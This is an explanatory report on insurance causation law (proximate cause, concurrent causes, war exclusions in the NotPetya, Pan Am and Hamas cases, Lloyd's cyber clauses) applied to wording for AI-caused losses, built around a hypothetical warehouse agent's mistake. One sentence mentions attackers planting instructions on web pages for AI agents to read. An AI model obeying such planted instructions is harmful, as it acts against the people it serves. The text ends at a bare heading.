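# Defining when an AI system caused a loss: wordings for insurance policies, catastrophe bonds and public backstops

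## How law and insurance decide what caused a loss

An insurance policy covers losses that have particular causes. A fire policy, for example, pays for fire damage but not for rot. Most policies also contain exclusions, which are clauses that remove losses with certain causes, such as war or pollution, from the cover. Many disputed claims are therefore arguments about what caused the loss, and judges in England and the United States have developed rules for settling them. Insurers, investors and governments now want contracts and statutes that depend on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused a loss, and courts will interpret the wording in light of these rules.

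In an invented but ordinary case, a food distributor runs its warehouses with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act through other software as well as write text. In October, a stock clerk types an instruction to clear out everything past its date. The agent looks up the stock through a connecting tool, but a recent update has made that tool swap days and months, so food good until 4 December appears to have expired on 12 April. A third of the warehouse's stock appears to have expired, which is unusual, but the model does not flag it. It drafts a disposal order, a shift manager approves the order without opening the list, and a contractor destroys £2 million of sound food.

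The loss has five possible causes. The model missed an anomaly that most clerks would have caught. The distributor had let the agent order disposals of any value. The clerk prompted the agent to act when a report would have been enough. The tool supplied wrong dates, and the manager approved a list without reading it.

Suppose the distributor's property policy excludes loss caused by AI. Its insurer will blame the model, while the distributor will blame the manager or the tool, which is ordinary database software. If the toolmaker has liability insurance, that insurer will also prefer to blame the model. A court hearing a negligence claim can divide the blame among the parties by percentage, but when a single loss can't be divided, an insurer either owes the money or doesn't. The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) gives a full modern account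 of how English law decides which cause counts. The financial regulator brought it as a test case against eight insurers over business closures in the Covid-19 pandemic. In the judges' view, the answer depends only on which risks the insurer agreed to carry under the contract, not on who was at fault.

### The but-for test and the bus

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which A is a cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without A. All five candidates in the warehouse pass. Correct dates would have saved the food, and so would a model that detected the wrong ones, a cap on disposals, a better prompt, or a manager who scrolled down. But many other things pass too. The UK Supreme Court gave the example of cargo lost when a ship sinks in a storm. The cargo would have been safe without the storm, but also if the ship had never been built or the buyer had never bought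 the goods. The court said that the test returns "a countless number of false positives". The test helps rule out causes but is not much use for choosing among those that remain.

The but-for test also occasionally rules out too much. If two fires start separately, merge, and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, then under the test neither fire caused the loss, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. The court adapted a similar example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. The bus would still have gone over if any one of them had not pushed, so under the test nobody's pushing destroyed it. The judges called that conclusion absurd.

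AI systems can easily produce losses of this kind. Suppose the distributor had run three models and destroyed stock only when at least two agreed, and all three had accepted the wrong dates. No single model's error would have been necessary for the loss, because the other two would still have agreed. The same problem arises in another of Stapleton's examples, where a board votes unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough.

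In the pandemic case, many of the policies covered business interruption following cases of a notifiable disease within a 25-mile radius of the premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed its restrictions in March 2020 even if that area had been free of Covid-19. They were probably right, but the court ruled against them. It held that each case of illness in the country by the date of the government's action was a separate and equally effective cause of that action, so a single case inside the radius was enough. The judges reasoned that no reasonable buyer of such cover would expect an epidemic to stay within the radius, and that if cases outside it could defeat the claim, the insurers would benefit from an exclusion they had never written. ICLR, the body that publishes the law reports, records a later ruling that applied the same analysis to clauses about disease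 at the premises themselves.

One of the insurers, QBE, made a fallback argument that the court should weigh the cases inside the circle against all those outside and ask whether the two groups had a similar causal impact. The court could find no rational way to do this. The policies did not specify whether half the cases had to be local, or 40%, or 30%. The judges did not object to arbitrary lines as such. A speed limit of 30 mph is arbitrary for a driver doing 31, and a radius of 25 miles is no more logical than one of 24 or 26, but people can apply both. A clause about losses due "mainly" or "substantially" to AI would require the same kind of weighing without setting a threshold.

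### The torpedo and the tide

When a loss has several but-for causes, insurance law uses the idea of proximate cause to choose among them. The proximate cause is the one the law treats as responsible for the loss, usually the dominant or most effective one. The name is misleading because "proximate" means nearest. Francis Bacon wrote in 1596 that the law looks to the near cause and not the remote one, and he meant the immediate cause. During the nineteenth century judges adopted a notion descended from Aristotle, the cause that produces the change, but kept the old word.

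The leading case is *Leyland Shipping Co Ltd v Norwich Union Fire Insurance Society Ltd*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1918. A German submarine torpedoed a ship 25 miles from Le Havre. The ship began to sink at the bow, but tugs helped it to a quay in the outer harbour, where a gale bumped it against the quay. The harbour authorities feared that it would sink there and block the quay, so they ordered it to a berth inside the outer breakwater. For two days it grounded each time the tide fell and floated again when the tide rose. Then its bulkheads gave way and it sank. The owners' insurance covered perils of the sea but excluded all consequences of hostilities, so the insurers owed them for the ship if the sea had sunk it, but not if the torpedo had.

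The House of Lords held that the torpedo caused the loss, even though the sea acted on the ship last. Lord Shaw explained that the proximate cause is the one "proximate in efficiency", and that a cause can remain effective even after other causes have arisen. Lord Dunedin thought the question was a matter of common sense and doubted that an ordinary man would find it difficult.

A century later the UK Supreme Court was warier of common sense, or at least of what it called "unguided gut feeling", and set a more definite test. It asked whether the peril made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of events, even if not in every conceivable circumstance. On that test, the torpedo damage caused the sinking because nothing abnormal happened between the two, since ships in harbours ordinarily meet gales and tides. People's actions in between don't normally count as an intervening act, meaning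 a later act, usually somebody's free choice, that breaks the chain between an earlier cause and the loss. The court indicated that an action would generally have to be wholly unreasonable or erratic to break the chain.

In the warehouse, the faulty tool is arguably the proximate cause, as the torpedo was, because once the dates were wrong the rest followed much as one would expect. But that depends on what was ordinary there. If shift managers always approve these orders unread, the manager's click is like the ebb tide, an ordinary event that doesn't displace the original cause. If the distributor designed the process on the assumption that a person would check each list, skipping the check looks much more like a new cause. The model is similarly hard to classify. It can be described as a conduit that passed on bad data as any software would, or as the one component whose job was to use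 judgement. Both descriptions are fair, and the proximate cause test doesn't settle which one a court should adopt.

### When two causes are equally strong

When no single cause dominates, the law calls two or more causes concurrent if they produce the same loss, either together or each alone. English law has two rules for concurrent causes, both restated by the UK Supreme Court. In the *Miss Jay Jay* (1987), a yacht sank because of adverse seas combined with a defective design. The policy covered the seas and neither covered nor excluded the design, so the insurer had to pay. But when a covered cause and an excluded cause are both proximate, the exclusion generally prevails. In *Wayne Tank* (1974), a factory burned down after an employee left untested, defective equipment switched on overnight with nobody watching it. The fire would not have started without both the carelessness and the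 defect. The policy covered the carelessness but excluded the defect, so the insurer owed nothing.

The two cases together show that if an AI fault and a covered cause contribute about equally to a loss, a policy that does not mention AI pays the whole loss, while the same policy with an exclusion for loss caused by AI pays none of it. Insurers speak of "silent AI" when a policy that does not mention AI covers AI losses.

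In *The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2023), the Court of Appeal applied the *Wayne Tank* rule to the 2021 explosion of a bomb dropped in 1942. The Luftwaffe had dropped it on farmland outside Exeter, where it failed to explode, and the university later built halls of residence nearby. When contractors dug up the bomb, an army disposal team could not take it away through built-up areas. The team tried to blow open the casing without setting off the charge, but the whole bomb exploded and damaged the halls. The university's policy excluded damage "occasioned by war", which both sides agreed meant proximately caused by war. The court held that the dropping of the bomb and its detonation were concurrent causes of roughly equal force. Because one of them fell within the exclusion, the university recovered nothing for the damage.

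Lord Justice Coulson saw some force in the university's point that the bomb alone had not made this damage inevitable. If the bomb had worked, it would have exploded in 1942 without damaging the halls, and the disposal team might have made it safe. But the bomb and the attempt to deal with it had together made the damage inevitable, and that was enough for concurrent causes. He also thought the details of the team's decisions were irrelevant unless something had broken the chain, as negligence might. Negligence seems a lower bar than "wholly unreasonable or erratic" conduct. The manager who approves an unread list falls between the two, because the approval is quite possibly negligent but perhaps not wholly unreasonable if everyone on the shift does the same.

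Clifford Chance's briefing *Causation in exclusion clauses* (2024) notes that the exclusion in the bomb case referred simply to "war" and could have been limited to "ongoing war". The same drafting issue arises with AI exclusions. A flaw left in a model by training may lie dormant for years before a user's sensible action triggers it, and an exclusion with no time limit will still apply to that flaw.

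Several American states treat a mix of covered and excluded causes differently. California's courts apply the efficient proximate cause rule to first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses rather than claims brought by others. When covered and excluded risks combine to cause a loss, the insurer pays if the predominant one is covered. In *Julian v. Hartford Underwriters Insurance Company* (2005), the Supreme Court of California traced the rule to a 1963 case in which a sewer pipe broke above badly compacted fill, and the house settled unevenly, cracking its foundation and walls. The policy excluded settling, but the court held that this exclusion did not decide the claim when the predominant cause might be something else. A Californian court therefore has to decide which cause mattered more, even where an English court could find the two about equal and apply the exclusion.

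### From "caused by" to "in any way involving"

Proximate cause is the default test under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, which English courts treat as stating the law for other insurance too. It applies "unless the policy otherwise provides", so the parties can write a different link between event and loss. The wording of that link, called the causal phrase, ranges from narrow to very broad.

The choice of causal wording may decide whether a policy pays. At a petrol station in Yorkshire, a sharp stone or similar object punctured an underground pipe, and the leaking fuel contaminated the site so badly that the business had to close. The policy excluded damage "caused by pollution or contamination". The law firm briefing HFW's *Exclusion clauses in insurance policies revisited by Court of Appeal* (2023) reports that two of the three appeal judges found for the garage. They read "caused by"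 as "proximately caused by", and held that the stone was the proximate cause and the pollution only a step between it and the damage. Optional sections of the same policy used the phrase "directly or indirectly caused by", which suggested to Lord Justice Popplewell that the drafter knew the difference. If the main exclusion had used that longer phrase, the garage would probably have lost. The four judges who considered the clause were evenly split, because the third appeal judge and the trial judge both thought the exclusion applied as written.

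The table shows the likely result for the warehouse loss in England as the exclusion's causal phrase broadens. The results are for a case in which a court finds the faulty tool to be the dominant cause and the model's failure to query the list a lesser one, and in which the property policy would pay without the AI exclusion.

| Exclusion for loss... | What the insurer must show | Result for the distributor |
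|---|---|---|
| "directly caused by" an AI system | The system was a dominant cause, arguably with nothing of substance between it and the loss | Insurer pays |
| "caused by" an AI system | The system was a proximate cause | Insurer pays, unless the court rates tool and model about equal |
| "arising out of" the use of an AI system | Usually much the same as "caused by" | Insurer probably pays |
| "directly or indirectly caused by" an AI system | The system was a real link in the chain | Insurer probably owes nothing |
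| "in any way involving" an AI system | The system had some part in the events | Insurer owes nothing |
| "directly or indirectly caused by" an AI system, whatever else contributed | The system contributed, however little | Insurer owes nothing |

Drafters tend to see more differences between causal phrases than English judges do. The policies in the pandemic case used "following", "as a result of", "arising from" and "in consequence of", and the UK Supreme Court did not think it useful to look for shades of difference among them. It accepted that "directly or indirectly" may signal a looser link, but Gatehouse Chambers' *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the importance of the proximate cause requirement*, a barristers' commentary on the petrol station case, warns drafters that even those words might not be enough.

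American courts have read the broader phrases more expansively. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a decision about losses from the NotPetya malware, collects several examples. An exclusion for claims "arising out of and in the course of employment" plainly applied to a claim for wrongful discharge. Another insurer had excluded any claim "in any way connected with" its policyholder's operations in certain New York counties, which defeated cover when a Home Depot worker was hurt using a blind-cutting machine that the policyholder had supplied and maintained. Nobody had to show that the operations were the main cause of the injury, or even a significant one. Under such wording, the distributor would have no cover even if the tool, the clerk and the manager had together caused all the damage and the agent had only drafted the email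 to the disposal contractor. Some of the AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026 use similarly broad wording.

The last row of the table is anti-concurrent causation wording, which excludes a loss if the excluded cause played any part, whatever else contributed. The homeowner's policy in the California case had a typical version, which excluded loss from landslides "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently or in any sequence". A phrase such as "in any way involving" loosens the required link between the AI system and the loss. Anti-concurrent wording makes other contributing causes irrelevant, so the distributor can no longer avoid the exclusion by proving that the tool mattered more.

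Neither California nor Washington State will enforce such words where a covered risk was the predominant cause. A Californian court would make the insurer pay in every row of the table's right-hand column, as long as the tool remained the predominant cause. The clearest reasoning comes from a 1990 appeal over a landslide on a slope that fire had stripped and heavy rain had then weakened. The policy excluded any loss that would not have occurred without earth movement, which turned the but-for test into an exclusion. The test again produces false positives, and here the policyholder bears the cost. The court said that enforcing the clause would turn an "all-risk" policy into a "no-risk" one, because an insurer can nearly always find some excluded contributor.

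In the 2005 case, rain set off a landslide that sent a tree into the homeowners' house. Their policy excluded weather conditions, but only where these contributed "in any way with" another excluded event such as a landslide. The homeowners argued that rain was a covered risk and the predominant cause of the loss. The Supreme Court of California ruled against them, holding that rain that causes a landslide is a separate peril from weather alone, and that the insurer had validly excluded that combination by name. By the same reasoning, a California court might reject an exclusion for any loss that AI contributed to but uphold one for a specific combination, such as an employee's approval of an AI system's mistaken output. The insurer would have to foresee that combination when drafting the policy.

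United Policyholders, in a note on *Artun Vardanyan v. AMCO Ins. Co*, said that many other states lack California's protection for policyholders, and that thousands of people learned this after Hurricane Katrina. The group campaigns for policyholders and had filed a brief in the case, but its description of the law is not controversial.

### Who has to prove it

In the *Merck* decision, the New Jersey Appellate Division set out the usual order of proof. The policyholder must first show that the loss comes within the basic terms of the policy. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies, a burden the court described as substantial. Under a policy against "all risks" of damage, the policyholder's part is easy because the distributor only has to show that the food is gone. Its insurer then has to establish what the model did and how much that mattered, and the insurer loses if the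 logs are missing or the developer has since replaced the model. The distributor controls most of the evidence but has little reason to keep good records unless the policy requires it.

Courts in New Jersey, as in most American states, read grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, and they resolve real doubt about a phrase in the policyholder's favour. They do so because the insurer wrote the policy, could have written it more clearly, and could have set its premium to match. The judges in *Merck* therefore declined to give the word "hostile" the widest meaning a dictionary would allow. These rules do not help a policyholder when the wording is plain, as the blind-cutting case shows. But broad causal wording does not make up for an unclear term. An insurer that excludes every loss "in any way involving artificial intelligence" still has to persuade a court that the software in question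 was artificial intelligence, and any real doubt about the term will count against the insurer.

English judges are more reluctant to read a clause against the insurer. HFW reports that all three judges in the petrol station case declined to read the pollution clause that way, because it was part of the description of what the policy covered. The trial judge in the Exeter case took a similar view of the war exclusion. A London insurer that writes its AI clause into the definition of the cover therefore makes it less likely that a court will read the clause against the insurer.

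### Excluding, triggering and opening a backstop

These rules developed through claims on ordinary policies, where an insurer and its customer can take their time arguing after the event. Merck was still in court with some of its insurers almost six years after NotPetya struck in June 2017. Such a long dispute over an exclusion is expensive but tolerable, because a judge has to apply the definition to only one loss, between two parties, and can hear from experts.

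A definition can also determine when a policy pays, most simply in a specialist policy that covers AI-caused loss. Unlike with an exclusion, the policyholder must prove that AI caused the loss, and an American court will read the wording broadly. If a property insurer excludes loss "caused by AI" and a specialist covers loss "caused by AI", a borderline loss may therefore fall under both policies. A more worrying mismatch arises if the property policy excludes loss "in any way involving" AI and the specialist policy covers only loss "directly caused by" it. The distributor, whose food was lost mainly because of a faulty date tool, with a model in the middle of the causal chain, could then have bought both policies and collect on neither.

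Other instruments have to pay much faster. In a catastrophe bond, investors put up money that they lose if a specified kind of disaster happens, and they want to know promptly whether it has. Many of these bonds use a parametric trigger, which releases a pre-agreed payment when a measured value passes a threshold, so nobody has to establish the proximate cause of the loss. Someone does have to choose, in advance, a measurement that changes when AI does damage and not otherwise. Any real measurement will sometimes trigger a payment when there was no loss, or fail to trigger one when there was, and this mismatch is called basis risk.

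A backstop is a government or industry arrangement that pays losses above what private insurers can bear. Its definition applies to a whole event rather than to a single policyholder. Often an official has to certify that the event qualifies, and that finding then applies to every insurer in the scheme and makes public money available. The official may face thousands of losses at once and cannot check whether the manager of each warehouse read the list.

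## The NotPetya lawsuits: Merck, Mondelez and the war exclusion

An expert for the drug company Merck told the New Jersey courts that underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced the war exclusion in the eighteenth century to keep war risks out of marine policies. The experts in that case agreed that "hostile or warlike action", or something close to it, has appeared in policies since the 1950s. After malware called NotPetya spread around the world in 2017, judges had to decide whether the phrase applied to a kind of attack its drafters could not have foreseen. An insurer that tries to apply an exclusion written for something else to an AI loss will have the same difficulty.

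### How the malware reached Merck

Merck, like other companies doing business in Ukraine, used a Ukrainian program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government there. By April 2017 attackers had broken into the vendor's source code and update system and put back doors in the updates. A Merck server in Ukraine automatically downloaded these updates. NotPetya arrived by this route on 27 June and infected about 10,000 machines in Merck's global network within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in all. It encrypted their data and left them unusable.

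NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, and victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. But no decryption key existed, according to *What is Hostile or Warlike*, a briefing for insurers by the law firm Kennedys. The malware spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft.

Merck lost about $1.4 billion, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief of Amici Curiae*, which several trade associations filed in support of Merck in 2023. Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Its insurers hired the security firm Kroll, which concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely orchestrated the attack. In August 2018 most of the insurers denied the claim under the war exclusion. Many later settled, and the eight that remained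 on appeal were disputing $699,475,000 of cover, just under 40% of the total limits.

### Why the exclusion did not apply

The policy excluded loss "caused by hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" if the action was by a government or sovereign power, by military, naval or air forces, or by an agent of any of these. Kennedys also quotes a closing sentence, which the appeal judges did not discuss, that applies the exclusion "regardless of any other cause or event" that contributed to the loss. This is anti-concurrent causation wording, the broadest treatment of cause that an insurer can write. The exclusion also covered a wide range of actors, but the insurers lost because it did not define "hostile" or "warlike".

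Before the New Jersey Appellate Division, Merck's insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya and relied on "hostile". They read it to mean adverse, antagonistic or merely unfriendly, so that the exclusion would apply to anything a government did out of ill will or a desire to harm. The court rejected this reading based on the exclusion's text. It held that hostile or warlike action by a government requires the involvement of military action, and that the exclusion did not mention government action motivated by ill will.

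The judges then looked at exclusions that New Jersey courts had enforced. One policy excluded claims for failure to dispose properly of a dead body, and the policyholders ran a cemetery and crematory accused of taking part in a scheme to harvest and sell body parts. Another excluded losses from lifting more than a machine's registered capacity, and the policyholder had admitted overloading its crane. In both cases the facts fit the exclusion's specific words, so no judge had to rely on the broadest dictionary definition. To exclude the NotPetya losses, the court would have had to stretch "hostile" to "its outer limit" and apply it to an attack on a firm that supplied accounting software to civilian customers. New Jersey law requires courts to read exclusions narrowly, so the insurers lost.

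The New Jersey judges found support in older war cases. In one, a war exclusion defeated a claim for a milk plant near Saigon that burned down when a parachute flare landed on it, because an aircraft had dropped the flare in connection with military operations. In another, an exclusion applied to a manufacturer's payments to Vietnam veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide whose only foreseeable use was to wage war in Vietnam. But in a 1922 case, the court held that a war-risk policy did not cover a collision between two merchant ships caused by faulty navigation, even though they were sailing in convoy only because of the war. The judges thought NotPetya was likewise not sufficiently linked to a military action or objective.

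### What the court left undecided

The appeal judges in *Merck* held that the war exclusion did not apply to the NotPetya attack, whether a private actor or a government had instigated it. The parties disputed attribution, meaning who launched the malware, but neither the trial judge nor the appeal judges resolved that dispute. The court also did not decide whether a Russian attack on Ukraine was the proximate cause of a loss in New Jersey. The law firm commentary DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023) concludes that proof of Russian responsibility would not have saved the insurers.

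The court also did not need to choose among competing causes of the damage. It came closest to causal reasoning in its convoy comparison, which concerned the link between the malware and a military operation, not the link between the malware and the damage to Merck's computers. The case is therefore not an authority on how to prove that a particular piece of software, or a particular person, caused a loss.

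The judges also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might apply to. If an army disabled its enemy's command network during a war and the malware spread to company systems, an insurer could still argue that the old wording applied.

### A malicious act "directed at" the policyholder

The grant of cover in Merck's policies also contained a phrase about actors and aims. One clause covered physical loss or damage to property, and defined such loss or damage to include the destruction, distortion or corruption of data and software. A separate clause, headed "non physical damage", covered lost income and extra expense when Merck's computers failed to operate, but only if the failure resulted directly from a malicious act "directed at the NAMED INSURED", Merck.

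It is debatable whether anyone directed NotPetya at Merck. The attackers sent their updates to M.E.Doc's existing customers, and the insurers' theory was that Ukraine was the target. But a 2020 American indictment that Kennedys quotes counted Merck among the victims "targeted". The New Jersey Appellate Division did not have to settle this, because it treated the claim as falling within both clauses unless the exclusion applied. If Merck had needed to rely on the second clause alone and the insurers had contested it, the company might have had to prove the intentions of attackers whose identity was in dispute.

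Such wording would often not cover a loss caused by AI. If the food distributor's agent corrupted the stock database instead of ordering a disposal, the first clause would cover the loss regardless of motive. But if the agent locked everyone out of the ordering system for a week and left the data intact, the distributor would have to rely on the second clause. That clause would not apply, because a model that makes a mistake has not committed a malicious act and has no target.

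A policy that covers only malicious acts against a chosen victim may not pay even when a criminal caused the loss. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page for any AI agent that reads it, which is malicious but not aimed at anyone in particular. A policy meant to cover AI failures should therefore not require malice or a chosen victim. In an exclusion, these requirements would help the policyholder, because the insurer would have to prove both.

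### The hijacked jumbo jet

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, had already dealt with remote causes and disputed actors in *Pan American World Airways, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1974). In September 1970 two men acting for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) boarded a Pan American Boeing 747 in Amsterdam and hijacked it over London. They made the crew fly to Beirut, where colleagues loaded explosives, and then to Cairo. The passengers got out before the explosives destroyed the aircraft, which was insured for about $24.3 million.

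Pan American's all-risk policies excluded war and related perils in exactly the same words that its London war-risk policies used to cover them, so a loss outside one set of policies would generally fall within the other. A differently worded US government policy provided cover above the London policies. A company worried that neither its ordinary policy, with an AI exclusion, nor its specialist AI policy would cover a loss might well want similarly matched wording. The matching words did not prevent a dispute, however. All the insurers denied the claim, and the all-risk and war-risk insurers argued for opposite readings of those words in a 24-day trial with thirty witnesses.

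The all-risk insurers argued that the war exclusion applied to the hijacking and relied on extensive evidence of Middle Eastern history, but the court disagreed. The exclusion applied to loss "due to or resulting from" the listed perils, which the judges read to mean that a listed peril had to be the proximate cause. They considered unrest in Jordan and the wars with Israel only "remote causes of causes", and held that for insurance purposes the mechanical cause of the loss was the two armed men who diverted the flight.

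The court also held that the seizure of the aircraft, rather than anything that happened afterwards, determined what kind of loss it was. The hijackers could just as well have blown it up over London, and the parties could not have intended the insurance to depend on a hijacker's whim. The ruling somewhat resembles the one on the torpedoed ship at Le Havre, since both courts attributed the loss to the event that had put the property beyond saving rather than to the last physical event.

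A court applying this approach to software would probably treat the program that issued a destructive command as the cause, and be reluctant to look back to how a developer had trained the underlying model. The judges added that an insurer who wants more remote causes to count can write that into the policy. The Second Circuit cited the decision as recently as October 2025, in a case between the oil company CITGO and an underwriter, but a federal court in Nevada treated it in 1994 as contrary authority on the words "resulting from".

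The court held that war means hostilities between governments, or at least between bodies that function as governments. The PFLP had between 600 and 1,200 members, and no state recognised it. The insurers argued that their list of terms, from "riot" through "insurrection" to "war", formed a continuum covering every degree of organised violence. The judges disagreed because each term had requirements besides its level of violence. A riot needed at least three people in one place, and an insurrection needed an intent to overthrow a government. The policies still covered a "vast number of nameless causes" that fell between the terms. A list such as "machine learning, neural networks and automated decision-making" may leave similar gaps.

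The insurers' case was also weaker because they had known of the risk and could have used better wording. Hijackers had taken more than 200 commercial aircraft in the preceding decade. London underwriters had drafted an exclusion for "unlawful seizure" of an aircraft in flight, and the American insurers knew its text by June 1969. In May 1970, four months before the loss, a committee of one American group recognised that the existing exclusions did not seem effective against hijackers.

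### Rockets and a television series

The Ninth Circuit applied the same requirement to Hamas in *Universal Cable Productions, LLC v. Atlantic Specialty Insurance Company* (2019). Hamas fired rockets from Gaza into Israel in the summer of 2014, and a production company moved its television series *Dig* out of Jerusalem at considerable expense. The company's policy covered terrorism but excluded "war" and "warlike action by a military force". The insurer, Atlantic, had never used the exclusions before. Its staff searched Google for news about the conflict, read one court decision, and denied the claim within two days.

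The trial judge thought that any layperson would call the conflict a war. The appeal judges held that California law instead required the word's special trade meaning, if the trade had one and both parties should have known of it. In insurance, "war" and "warlike action" required a sovereign or an entity that functioned as one. Hamas had never controlled all of Palestine, had agreed in June 2014 to give up its governing role, and had no recognition from the US government. The judges therefore held that the two exclusions did not apply, and sent a further exclusion, for insurrection and rebellion, back to the trial court.

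The case also involved two possible causes of the move, the rockets and the military response by Israel, a sovereign state. The trial judge reasoned that Israel's actions had "directly or indirectly contributed" to the decision to move, which was enough for the exclusion to apply. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning under California's efficient proximate cause rule. The rockets were the predominant cause of the move, so Israel's contribution did not trigger the exclusion.

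Knott, Brady and Ochoa Chavarria (2022) criticised the decision for preferring a technical meaning of "war" to the plain one, and warned of sweeping consequences for how policies are read in California. The New Jersey judges in *Merck* relied on the ordinary meaning and also read the exclusion narrowly. Centuries of cases and treatises discuss what war means in a policy. An insurer relying on the word "AI" could not count on either kind of meaning, because insurers have hardly begun to establish a trade meaning for the term and its ordinary meaning keeps changing.

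### Mondelez, and how both disputes ended

The snack maker Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and claimed more than $100 million from Zurich American. Its property policy expressly covered damage to data and software from the malicious introduction of machine code. *Insurance in Times of War* (Masters 2022), a lecture on the litigation, sets out the policy's war exclusion. Like Merck's, the exclusion applied to "hostile or warlike" action by much the same actors, but it also reached loss caused "directly or indirectly" and had anti-concurrent wording. Under the reasoning later adopted in New Jersey, the extra causal wording would have made no difference, because Zurich would still have had to prove a hostile or warlike action.

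Zurich changed its position several times. SecurityWeek reports that in March 2018 Zurich was still classing NotPetya as ransomware and citing it as a reason for companies to buy cyber insurance. According to Masters, Zurich first agreed to advance $10 million, then denied the claim on 1 June, withdrew the denial in July and reinstated it in October. Mondelez sued in Illinois the day after the reinstatement.

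The trial was to decide whether the exclusion applied. It was also to decide how many policy limits were available, because two releases of the malware had hit two separate sets of servers. The same dispute over limits would arise if an AI agent made the same error in two warehouses, and defining AI-caused loss will not resolve it unless the drafter also defines what counts as one event.

Mondelez and Zurich settled without a verdict on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to end (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). Zurich told SC Media only that the parties had "mutually resolved the matter".

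Merck's case went further, to the New Jersey Supreme Court, which agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports that the parties settled on 3 January 2024, just before oral argument. The intermediate appeal court's opinion is therefore the highest ruling in either dispute. The terms of this settlement are also confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

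### Should the insurers have won?

The insurers' case was better than the result suggests. By February 2018 the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia had all officially blamed Russia for NotPetya, and the White House had called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. The exclusion applied to "hostile *or* warlike" action, in peace as well as war, which suggests that "hostile" was meant to add something to "warlike". It also listed governments separately from armed forces, which is a little odd if only military action counts. Garrie and Rosen (2019) thought it would be difficult to argue that NotPetya was not hostile, and saw the real question as whether the attack could be attributed to a state.

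The law firm Kennedys objected to the trial judge's ruling, which had confined the exclusion to "traditional forms of warfare", because the word "traditional" appeared nowhere in the policy. The firm also pointed out that the exclusion did not mention bombs, aeroplanes or rockets, and that nobody would say an insurer had to list them.

The appeal judges answered part of this objection by requiring military action rather than traditional weapons. But they did not explain why NotPetya had no military objective if it was an attack by military intelligence officers on a country in conflict with Russia. They stressed that the target was a civilian software firm with civilian customers, though that alone cannot settle the matter. One of the cases they quoted concerned a passenger on the *Lusitania*, a British ship that a German submarine sank during the First World War. The New York courts had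 held that his death was due to war although he was not a combatant.

Merck's supporters had a stronger argument, which was that the insurers could have excluded cyber losses explicitly but had not. The National Association of Manufacturers and its allies told the Supreme Court that a standard clause called CL380, which excludes loss from the use of computers or malicious code "as a means of inflicting harm", had been available since 2003. Some of Merck's insurers had put cyber exclusions in their policies before NotPetya, but the eight on appeal had not. The associations also said that insurers made a "tacit admission" that their old war clauses did not apply when they later rewrote them. That argument is weaker, since an insurer may clarify a clause without conceding that the old wording did not apply.

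The associations stressed that the ruling did not depend on resolving ambiguity against the insurers, which would have raised the question of whether a company as large as Merck deserved that help. Still, the outcome would be easier to defend on that ground. "Hostile" can reasonably be read either to cover what happened or to cover only acts of war, and an insurer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake should have said which it meant.

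### What an AI drafter can take from the cases

The first lesson is to name the technology, but that is not enough if the rest of the wording describes the wrong kind of event. CL380 names computers, software and malicious code, and would quite possibly have excluded Merck's loss. It would not exclude the distributor's spoiled stock, because nobody used the agent as a means of inflicting harm.

An AI clause also needs to define the actor. *Pan American* and *Universal Cable* both depended on whether an armed group was enough like a government. Since several firms may have supplied parts of one AI system, the clause has to specify whether it concerns the model, the product built on it, or the company that deployed the product. The word "agent" is risky if left undefined. In Merck's exclusion it meant someone acting for a government, but if a policy excludes loss caused by the policyholder's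 "agents" without defining them, the parties could dispute whether the term includes software.

Existing policy terms are a poor substitute for either definition. An insurer that treats an AI error as a "malicious act", or as the conduct of an "employee", will be asking a court to extend an old term to a new kind of event, which the New Jersey judges refused to do with "hostile". Where the actor's identity matters, the policy should also specify how the parties will establish it. The Lloyd's market had begun to do this in new cyber war clauses while Merck was still in court.

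## The Lloyd's cyber war clauses: writing down who decides attribution

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which groups called syndicates insure risks. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), a trade body for the firms that manage the syndicates, publishes model clauses that insurers can adopt or change. In November 2021 it issued four war exclusions for cyber policies, numbered LMA5564 to LMA5567. The clauses leave out the word "hostile", which Merck's insurers were relying on, and exclude losses from a "cyber operation", which they define. They also set out how the insurer and the policyholder decide whether a state was responsible.

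Lloyd's, which oversees the market, then made such exclusions compulsory. Its Market Bulletin Y5381 of August 2022 applied to standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. The law firm Simmons & Simmons lists the minimum terms in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026). A policy had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or ability to function. It had to specify whether it covered computers outside the affected state. It also needed a "robust basis" for attributing an attack to a state. The broker Marsh explained in *A cyber continuum* that Lloyd's did not want insurers to be able to say "we will decide". In January 2023, before the requirement took effect, the LMA replaced its clauses with shorter ones.

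### LMA5564 and its replacement

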